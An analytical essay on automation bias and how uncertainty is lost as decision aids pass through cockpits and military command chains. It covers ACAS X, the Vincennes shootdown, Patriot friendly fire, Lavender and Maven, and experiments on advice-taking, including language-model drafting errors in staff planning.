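Stated trust again predicted behaviour poorly. In a questionnaire, students were roughly neutral about the aid, even where it had clearly improved their decisions. Students who trusted the aid more had better scores only in the group with the strongest aid.

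The icing experiment and this one both suggest that people can use a probability for the case at hand, but two studies are a narrow base for a general conclusion. The icing experiment had only 30 pilots, and this one used mainly students, who risked nothing by flying into a simulated storm. Neither tested an aid whose confidence estimates were badly wrong.

Experts may have a different difficulty from students. Parmar cites a 2013 study of air traffic management by Gibbons, Holst and Jonsson, in which experienced operators understood that weather forecasts were uncertain but could not factor this into their decisions. A controller deciding whether to close a route needs to know at what probability closing it becomes worthwhile, and knowing that the forecast may be wrong does not provide that threshold.

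### What pilots think of uncertain forecasts

Weather services usually obtain such probabilities by running many forecasts, with slightly different starting conditions or several models, and counting how many predict heavy rain in the same place. If four of five runs do, the map shows 80% there. That figure may not be calibrated, because models that share a flaw can all be wrong together.

Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, showed 18 non-airline pilots three versions of a moving weather map. One showed only past radar images, another added a single forecast, and the last added probabilities from many forecasts. As a group, the pilots preferred both forecasts to the past images and thought that either would keep them significantly safer. They rated the probabilities slightly above the single forecast, but that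 difference could be due to chance. Individual opinions varied widely, and not every pilot preferred the forecasts.

These are mostly opinions, and the helicopter experiment showed how much opinions can differ from performance. Knecht also warns that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, and that most pilots have no training in probability.

He also raises a problem that applies even to pilots who never read the percentages. A map that combines many forecasts covers every place where any of them puts a storm, so its storm is always larger than the storm in any single forecast. An earlier study had suggested that pilots may keep further away from probabilistic storms merely because they look bigger. If so, a researcher could mistake the greater distance for an understanding of risk. To rule this out, an experiment would have to include a storm of the same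 size with no probabilities attached.

### Why ACAS X gives one instruction

The collision avoidance system ACAS X calculates with probabilities throughout but, unlike a confidence display, does not show them to the crew, who hear only "climb" or "descend". An example with invented figures shows what the crew would gain or lose by seeing those probabilities.

Another aircraft is descending towards yours. It has a 90% chance of levelling off above you and a 10% chance of continuing down. Engineers have assigned a penalty of 1,000 to a near-collision and a penalty of 5 to any instruction, because instructions disrupt the flight and distract the crew.

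| Action | Chance of a near-collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2% | 20 |
| "Descend" | 0.2% | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| "Climb" | 9.5% | 95 + 5 = 100 |

The system issues the instruction "descend", although in 98 of 100 such cases there would be no near-collision without it. A crew that saw "2% risk of near-collision" might well decide to wait, and would usually feel justified afterwards. With these penalties, an instruction is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. Few people would apply so low a threshold on their own, and none could work it out in the time available.

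The real table also covers the option of waiting. Engineers calculate it backwards from the aircraft's closest point, so the penalty for giving no instruction now already accounts for the best instruction the system could give a second later. Often it is better to wait and see whether the other aircraft levels off. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a system that alerted pilots constantly and well in advance could in theory be perfectly safe, but it would be unsuitable for actual operations. The penalty attached to each instruction keeps the system from alerting pilots so early and so often.

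The calculation depends on how pilots respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that earlier work on this kind of logic assumed a fixed response to every alert, and that safety can suffer when pilots depart from it. They extended the method to allow for uncertain responses. In the example, if only half of all crews obeyed "descend", its average cost would rise from 7 to 16, barely better than giving no alert. Time a crew spends checking the instruction therefore makes it less effective.

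The two crews must also take compatible actions. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If each crew instead received a percentage and made its own choice, both might descend. This happened over Lake Constance in 2002, when only one crew followed its system's instruction.

A visible score is more useful in icing than in a near-collision. A pilot who follows wrong advice about ice can feel that the aircraft is not recovering, weigh that evidence with the score, and sometimes still have time to try the other response. No other crew depends on the pilot's choice. In a near-collision, the pilot may not see the other aircraft, and learns that a manoeuvre was wrong only when it is too late to change it.

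The crew's remaining checks are more about their own aircraft than about whether the system's advice is right. Before the flight, they confirm that the system is working and in the right mode. During an encounter, they check that the aircraft reaches the required rate of climb or descent, and listen for a changed instruction, because the system may strengthen or reverse its advice if the other aircraft behaves unexpectedly. They may depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example when a stall or ground proximity warning sounds. They also tell the controller about the instruction, because the controller cannot see the calculation and should then stop giving that aircraft conflicting instructions.

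## How a probability passes through a command post

A pilot who reads a confidence score about ice can also feel how the aircraft responds, but a commander seldom has both a score and direct evidence. Several people handle a detection before it reaches the officer who decides, and each passes on a slightly different version.

In this invented example, software on a drone marks a shape under some trees as a rocket launcher and scores it at 80%. An analyst thinks a launcher there has a 90% chance of belonging to the rocket battalion the headquarters is looking for. A targeting officer thinks there is a 75% chance it will still be there in an hour. The chance that a strike in an hour would hit a launcher from that battalion is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%. Each of the three estimates could honestly be called "likely", and the commander may hear only that a launcher from the battalion is at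 a certain grid reference.

| Step | What the person sees | How they could check it | How the uncertainty can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | The image, a box around the shape, "80%" | Look at the image, or fly round for another view | The operator reports "launcher" |
| Analyst | The report, perhaps one still image, other intelligence | Ask for the full video or a separate source | The written assessment leaves out the score |
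| Officer who keeps the shared map | A symbol with a short label | Trace the symbol back to the reports behind it | Probable and confirmed launchers get the same symbol |
| Targeting officer | A row in a list, with type, place and priority | Compare the row with the analyst's notes | Everything above the cut-off looks equally certain |
| Staff officer who drafts the recommendation | The list and the available weapons | Ask what would change if the row were wrong | The discussion moves on to which weapon to use |
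| Commander | A recommendation and a deadline | Ask who saw the launcher, and when | The answer has to be yes or no |

The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon named this process "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. It happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. The recipient can hardly judge the conclusion and has to decide instead whether to trust the sender. March and Simon didn't regard this as a malfunction, and a headquarters would struggle to reach decisions if everyone forwarded all their evidence.

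Attaching the original score to every message would solve only part of the problem. The 80% is the estimated probability that the shape is a launcher, while the commander needs to know whether a strike would hit the right launcher. Someone has to combine the three judgements, but many staffs don't assign anyone to do it.

The cut-off for the target list causes a different problem if the list no longer shows the scores, because the commander cannot tell which entries are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a list has ten entries, five scored at 95% and five at 72%, and the scores are well calibrated. On average 1.65 of the ten are wrong, and the five weaker entries account for 1.4 of those. A commander with time to have five entries checked would catch 1.4 errors on average by choosing the weaker ones. Without the scores, the commander would have to choose at random and would catch only about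 0.8.

### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 is one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow a report from person to person, because the cruiser USS *Vincennes* recorded its own data. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared those recordings with what the crew remembered.

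The official record doesn't support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify an aircraft's type. An operator entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after takeoff. The system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a Mode III reply, the IFF signal that civil aircraft use. Military aircraft can send that signal too, so the reply did not prove that the track was an airliner.

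The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter started with the setting of the unit that picked up IFF replies. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shared with airlines. An operator had to move the unit by hand, and it stayed pointed at the airfield while the symbol moved towards the ship. The unit later showed a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft send. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

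The supervisor knew that one unit had shown this reply once, or at most twice. He announced a possible F-14. Another operator then attached the label "F-14" to the symbol on the large screens in front of the captain, which had room for 24 characters and could not show altitude. An officer looking at those screens saw the symbol labeled as a fighter, with no indication of how little evidence supported the label.

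The second error concerned altitude. An operator called the tactical information coordinator reported over the ship's internal network that the aircraft was descending, while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same reading on his console but didn't look at it, and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who had reported this. The captain, William Rogers, was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats and had set his own display to follow it. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, he decided to fire at the aircraft. The airliner was then at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing.

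Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. If they had all heard it over the same headsets, the captain seemed to have four sources but had only one.

The reason the first operator reported a descent is still disputed. Fogarty suggested that the operator may have read out the range, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude. Medical officers who advised the investigation thought that stress had led him to fit the data to an attack he already expected. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes the error to a mix-up over track numbers. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet far away. On this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending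 at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks on the data link because no two aircraft carried the same number at the same time, but one entry in his timeline fits Cox's version. An operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the recordings show about 380. The timeline does not record whether the operator told anyone what he had seen, so Cox's explanation is possible but unproven.

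The air-defence adviser made much the same mistake as the students who followed a false directive without looking at their gauges, except that he relied on a colleague instead of a machine. None of these explanations makes his mistake a case of algorithm aversion.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and censured the officer who passed it on. Crowe thought the report was probably not decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship, ignored its warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

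### Time, rank and shared responsibility

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, and that a captain has to rely on his team. That is a fair defence of Rogers, who was busy with the boats, but a weaker one of his adviser, who could have checked the altitude at a glance. A staff short of time has to choose which reports to verify, and the altitude deserved checking more than most because it had just changed direction and would affect the decision to shoot.

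Rank affected what the captain heard. One officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft stayed labelled as a fighter, and the officer did not speak up again. The coordinator, who believed the aircraft was descending, used every gap in the radio traffic to repeat his reports, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty found that the coordinator considered the officer in charge of his section weak and inexperienced, and had taken over a leading role himself. This is broadly consistent with March and Simon's earlier theory that the people who turn evidence into conclusions gain influence over the decision, whatever their formal rank.

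Approval from a superior can look like an independent check without being one. Rogers's commander, an admiral aboard another ship, had no usable live data from the *Vincennes*. He relied on the same report as Rogers, that an F-14 was closing on the ship, when he told the crew to warn the aircraft first and agreed to the engagement.

Responsibility was also spread between ships. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, correctly judged that it was no threat. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner because it was climbing gradually and gave off none of the signals he would expect from an F-14. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, a few miles away, had a clearer picture from the far better radar of its AEGIS system. Two of his crew also remembered identifying a passenger flight and telling a more senior officer, who did not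 remember hearing it.

In a slower war, deference to rank can distort the numbers. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American forces measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and headquarters used the exaggerated figures in its calculations. He cites a later survey in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. A staff whose commander likes high confidence scores could inflate them in the same way.

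Many advocates of AI in headquarters expect staffs to become smaller, partly because large command posts are easy to find and hit. How much checking a smaller staff would lose depends on who leaves. Skitka's student pairs, who watched the same screen, made as many errors as students who worked alone, so three officers reading one display may be hardly safer than one officer. But an engineer who knows the bridge, or a supply officer who knows how much fuel there is, can catch a mistake that the rest of the staff would miss.

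### When command sets the error rate

In 2003, American Patriot batteries applied a threshold in a war it was not designed for. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against missiles that home on radar, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its automatic mode and its crews' trust in the software would have made sense under heavy missile attack. In 30 days, however, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

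With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, a battery could have misidentified a friendly aircraft at most about 2.5 million times. Two shootdowns would then be a rate of less than one in a million, though the true rate was higher because no battery could see every flight. Yet of the eleven targets that the board describes Patriot engaging, two were friendly, or nearly one in five. A crew about to fire needs this second figure, although an engineer could cite the first as evidence of an excellent classifier.

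It was hard for the crews to notice this. The board found that the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak link even to its own battalion. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the engagements had spent twelve years in training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined.

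Whether the crew that shot down the British Tornado showed automation bias depends partly on what its orders required. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Its investigators found no negligence. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules of engagement had not been robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. But Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

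One way to separate the two explanations is to ask what a careful operator would have done under the same orders. If the orders are to fire at any track that meets the criteria and gives no IFF reply, a careful operator fires too, and whoever wrote the orders made the error. If the orders require a further check and the operator skips it because the screen looks convincing, the error is automation bias. By this test, the Tornado shootdown was mainly a failure of policy. The test is less clear when an army teaches crews to trust the software, because the bias is then part of how they were trained to do the job. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

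Crowe's defence of Rogers depends on a policy of the same kind. He argued that the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. After the missile attack that nearly sank the USS *Stark* the year before, Washington had told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at. That amounts to a low threshold for firing, because it treats failing to recognise an attack as far worse than shooting at the wrong aircraft. Better information about the aircraft would therefore have changed the decision only if it had been almost conclusive.

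A commander can set such a threshold deliberately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use a decision aid, and that units prepare to change its settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change. An operator who sees only the list may not know that the threshold has changed. If a list of 1,000 names is 90% correct and a lower threshold adds another 1,000 names that are 60% correct, the whole list is 75% correct, and an operator who still assumes 90% will check too little of it.

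### Lavender and Maven

This distinction is central to the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the claims of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that the score needed to make someone a target changed over time. They said the army had approved wide use of the system after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

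The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that date but said it followed the law. The order concerned how many bystanders a strike might kill and does not show how the scores were used.

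If the officers' account is right, their superiors knew that about one name in ten was wrong and accepted that error rate. In that case, an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds was mostly following policy, and retraining him to be more sceptical would change little unless the policy changed. If the military's account is right, the rules required a real examination, and an analyst who merely confirmed the system's answer broke them, possibly because of automation bias. Only records of who examined what, and for how long, could show which account is right and therefore at which level of command the fault lies.

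An outsider can say even less about individual decisions with Maven. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System that grew out of it puts detections and other military data on a shared map. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, a January 2026 paper by four serving American officers (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026), uses Project Maven's part in targeting to illustrate "interaction", a form of joint work in which people and software decide in turn, each using the other's output as input. Uncertainty can be absorbed at every handover. But the description doesn't include how often officers overrule the software or how often the software is wrong.

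A strike prepared with Maven could go wrong because of an old map, a bad intelligence report, a permissive order or an officer who followed a false detection. Knowing that a headquarters used the system is not enough to tell which of these happened. To call such a strike a case of automation bias, investigators would have to establish what the screen showed, what other evidence the officers could have consulted, and whether they consulted it.

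### Language models in staff planning

A language model that drafts the recommendation adds another step between the drone and the commander. The model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the draft, so the staff has to check the draft itself.

Three captains on the staff of a brigade in the US 101st Airborne Division wrote the most detailed favourable account, for West Point's Modern War Institute. At an exercise at Fort Polk in Louisiana, their plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later a language model had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The staff also used AI tools to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, and sent a warning order to subordinate units within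 an hour of receiving the division's order. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises.

People checked every product and found that the drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains call this "hidden confidence", because the wrong passages were as polished as the right ones. They credit their section chiefs, who refused to treat a draft as already checked.

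The account comes from the people who did the work, and it includes no comparison brigade or error count. The captains could list only the mistakes that somebody noticed. As an invented example, if an order contains 200 names, times and places, the model gets 2% of them wrong, and the section chiefs catch 90% of the errors, then drafts would average four errors and about a third of finished orders would still contain at least one. Tired officers also make mistakes when they write orders by hand, so the useful comparison would be between the two error rates, but nobody at Fort Polk measured them.

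Machine drafting also changes how officers check an order. An officer who writes a paragraph about a river crossing has to look up the bridge and may find that it is too weak, while one who reviews a finished paragraph has to decide to look. Readers of a rough draft could also see from a gap or a question mark that someone was unsure. A transcript records the same doubt when a plans officer says "probably the northern bridge, I'd have to check", but the format of an order has no obvious place for it. If the model writes "cross at the northern bridge", it drops the uncertainty, as a hurried staff officer would, and the section chiefs will find the problem only if they remember the conversation or know the bridge.

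A wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 went less well. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team of course participants who were planning for the Army's Pacific command. The organisers had discouraged them from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, running the language model GPT-4o on a classified network, for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

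They attribute it to automation bias and to anchoring on the first proposal. They also call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it consists of one team's behavior and one remembered remark. The team might have stuck with a confident colonel's first proposal just as long. The remark is better evidence of deference to the machine specifically, because the speaker repeated the model's approval after the team had found the flaw. But only one person made it, and the article does not say that the others agreed.

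A second exercise, on 1 July 2025, revealed a different failure. Student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply follow Donovan, since their final policy was much less aggressive than its first recommendation. But neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The episode is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because the students missed Taiwan too and the scenario had given no hint of it. It does show that asking a model for ideas may not reveal what a group has overlooked.

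Silver and colleagues write that working with a model step by step could shorten planning from days to hours, but this is a projection, not a measurement. They also cite a study in which people trained in AI worked 25% faster than those without AI, while untrained users did worse when they applied it to tasks beyond its abilities.

The brigade and the War College team used the model at different stages. The brigade's commander, operations officer and plans officer worked out the possible courses of action by hand, then had the model write up the result. They also had it pose awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The War College team asked the model for a plan first and judged it afterwards. Officers who already have a plan can notice when a draft departs from it, which may explain why the brigade caught its errors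 sooner. But the brigade staff had also trained together and knew their own units, either of which could also explain the difference.

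## Experiments on identification, targeting and planning tasks

The War College team may have deferred to a machine, or merely to the first plan proposed, and nobody can rerun that exercise to find out. An experiment can separate the two explanations because researchers decide in advance when the aid will be wrong and can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. The military experiments here mostly concern decisions that take a few seconds, such as whether to shoot at a figure or how to classify an aircraft.

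### Identification aids on a rifle

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes a rifle-mounted device meant to reduce friendly fire. The device sends out a laser signal, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes and answers. A reply identifies a friend, but silence is ambiguous, as with an unanswered IFF challenge, because an enemy, a civilian and a friend with a broken transponder all fail to reply.

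Three of the project's researchers, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, wanted to know whether people rely too much or too little on the aid's silence. They measured sensitivity, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how much evidence a person demands before shooting. Both can be calculated from how often the person shoots enemies and how often they shoot friends. Counting mistakes would not have answered the question, because even someone who uses the aid perfectly will sometimes shoot a friend with a broken transponder.

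For any mix of friends and enemies there is a best response bias, and the researchers compared each participant's bias with it. With *a* and *b* standing as before for the costs of shooting a friend and of letting an enemy go, the best rule is to shoot when

likelihood ratio of what the soldier sees > (*a* / *b*) × (chance of a friend / chance of an enemy)

The earlier threshold for firing can also be written in odds. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad and 80% of the figures that give no reply are enemies. The soldier should then shoot unless the figure's appearance is more than four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If only 60% are enemies, the threshold falls to one and a half times. A soldier who demands the same visual evidence in both situations is ignoring the aid's reliability, and one who shoots at every figure that gives no reply is relying on the aid too much.

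Participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the aid was. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance both became more appropriate. Because the figure was the same for every target, participants could not use it to identify doubtful cases, but they could use it to judge how far to rely on the aid when it gave no response.

People who thought the aid was reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it relied on it more. But belief in its reliability was not closely correlated with reliance. Bryant takes this as a sign that belief affects behaviour through trust, but the evidence is thin. If each of the two links had a correlation of 0.6, belief and reliance would have a correlation of 0.36, and an experiment would need nearly 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A weak correlation in a small experiment fits his explanation, but it would also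 fit belief having no influence at all.

A second experiment tested whether simulated aids differ from real prototypes in ways that matter. It varied how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took. These changes affected how much people trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it.

The third experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability on screen. One was a graphic that faded and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The researchers also varied whether this information was part of the identification display or separate from it. People were better at telling enemies from friends with the fading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown within the identification display.

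Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found that the format in which an aid showed its confidence made no difference. The difference in tasks may explain why the results conflict. A participant in a signal detection study looks at one screen and can take in a number in any format, while someone aiming a rifle may never look at a separate display. If so, a combined display helps mainly because people notice the information, and it would help less when a staff officer has already read the score.

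### When the aid is often wrong, or late

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire test in which twelve military police soldiers used M16 rifles fitted with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and had to decide under time pressure whether to engage targets that were either friendly or threats. Both the goggles and the system's reliability made a significant difference.

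Testing the aid and poor vision together makes sense because poor vision removes the soldier's means of checking the aid. If 60% reliable means that the aid was right about 60% of the targets, it was only slightly better than a coin toss. A soldier with clear goggles could usually ignore such an aid without doing worse, but one who could barely see had little other information. With twelve soldiers, the experiment could detect only large effects. It also doesn't show how soldiers would treat an aid that is wrong once in a hundred times, where complacency is more dangerous.

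An aid can also be accurate but out of date. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared an aid that interrogates a target with one that shows the positions of friendly forces. Participants had to shoot only enemy figures. They did better with either aid than without one, and neither aid was superior. But the tracking display helped much less when it received positions ten seconds late, whether or not participants knew about the delay.

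Telling people about a weakness helped in one experiment and made no difference in another, probably because people could act on the first warning but not on the second. A soldier who learns that 80% of silent figures are enemies can adjust how much evidence to require before shooting. A soldier who learns that the positions are ten seconds old knows only that a friend walking at 1.4 metres a second could be up to 14 metres from the marked spot in any direction, an area of about 600 square metres. Even with this accurate warning, the soldier still has to identify the figure by eye.

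*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that giving users feedback about their own trust, in order to calibrate it, did not make their use of automation more accurate. The feedback also did not add to the benefit of making the automation more transparent.

### What a soldier expects to see

A warning before a patrol can change a decision as much as a score on a screen can. In an experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village without a decision aid and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. They read a short briefing before each block of 12 encounters, and some briefings mentioned a general threat.

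After a threat briefing, the reservists reported more hostile contacts. They did not identify significantly more of the real enemies, but there was a marginal increase in the number of friends and neutrals they mistook for enemies. They got better at finding enemies only when the figures had more identifying features or more noticeable ones. The briefing seems to have made the reservists willing to call a figure hostile on less evidence, without making them better at telling enemies from others.

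Lowering the threshold after a warning is reasonable if the warning is true. But if the intelligence behind the warning has also raised an aid's score, the soldier counts it twice.

Bryant and Smith also studied what happens when the features that identify friends and enemies are unreliable. In most conditions, particular uniforms, equipment or behaviour distinguished enemies from friends. In others, a friend might have a feature that normally belonged to an enemy, or the features of enemies were uncertain. Participants shot more friends when friends' features were uncertain, especially if the misleading feature was easy to notice. Uncertainty about enemies' features mainly affected how many enemies they shot.

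People have trouble with uncertain evidence even without a machine. They can keep relying on a noticeable feature after it has stopped being a reliable sign. An aid that combines several weak signs into one calibrated score could help by weighting each sign according to how reliable it has been. But a soldier who sees both the score and the feature may still give the feature too much weight.

### West Point cadets and civilians

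*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 civilians. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn carried out in 2022 and published in 2024. To make the groups comparable, the researchers kept only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

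Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. All three features were visible enough to identify the aircraft in the five easier rounds, but one feature was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

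After giving a first answer, participants received advice from what they were told was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants were then reminded of their first answer and could keep it or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

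The comparison with a human adviser is the part missing from the War College anecdote. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice. Among the matched civilians the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so in this task people seem to have responded to advice as such, with little regard to whether it came from a machine. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, without explanation, but the cadets switch much less in both.)

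In the easier rounds, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the AI was right in about half of the trials they cover. Half of the eight advice conditions used AI, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and the civilians 1,560. The paper counts 516 and 1,592, which suggests that it included all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Dividing by only the trials in which the advice was wrong roughly doubles both rates.

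| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if these were half | 8% | 18% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with right advice, if these were half | 89% | 90% |

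The higher rates agree with the paper's own statistical model, which used only trials with wrong advice. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the model estimates that cadets still followed wrong advice less often than civilians (8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2%).

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and conclude that both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. But if only half the advice was right, their figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations. A simpler explanation is that the count includes trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who correctly says "hostile", hears the AI say "hostile" and keeps the answer has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues do not report in the appendix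 how often the advice and first answer disagreed, so readers cannot check this explanation there.

The cadets' practice scores allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. They were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 199 of the roughly 258 correct recommendations matched the answers they had already given. They would have disagreed with the other 59 or so, and rejected the AI's correct answer in about 30 of those cases. The same calculation for civilians, who were right 52% of the time in practice, gives rejections in about 304 of 382 disagreements, or 80%. The cadets could thus have been considerably less averse than the civilians, although the paper finds no difference. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of correct recommendations. If the cadets received 245 instead of 258, their rejection rate rises from about half to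 about 70%.

Even a true rejection rate would not show aversion in the sense of refusing an aid that is more accurate than the alternative. Advice that is right half the time is worthless when there are only two possible answers, so rejecting it did not reduce participants' accuracy on average. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft unaided would have done best to ignore every recommendation. Participants did not know the advice was worthless, and the description of the adviser as extensively tested suggested the opposite, so the rejections may still reflect their attitudes.

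### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The simplest explanation for the cadets' lower error rate is that they were better at identifying aircraft. The civilians scored 52% during practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the adviser's answer, and even a correct guess is no evidence against the advice.

However, the better-performing cadets had more opportunities to make the error, because someone whose first answer is wrong already agrees with the wrong advice and cannot be misled by it. If practice scores again stand in for first answers, the cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and the civilians in about 35%. This comparison favors the cadets even more, but many of the correct answers the civilians gave up would have been lucky guesses.

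The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill. If every civilian had guessed every time, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. The variation in their scores was therefore mostly luck, and adjusting for the scores removes little of the difference in skill.

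The civilians also all answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of those three years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task did not change and most people still know little about AI. The task did stay the same, but people's attitudes to AI advice may have changed a great deal as they began to use chatbots. The cadets were also at an American academy, while the civilians were spread over nine countries. American university students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison group.

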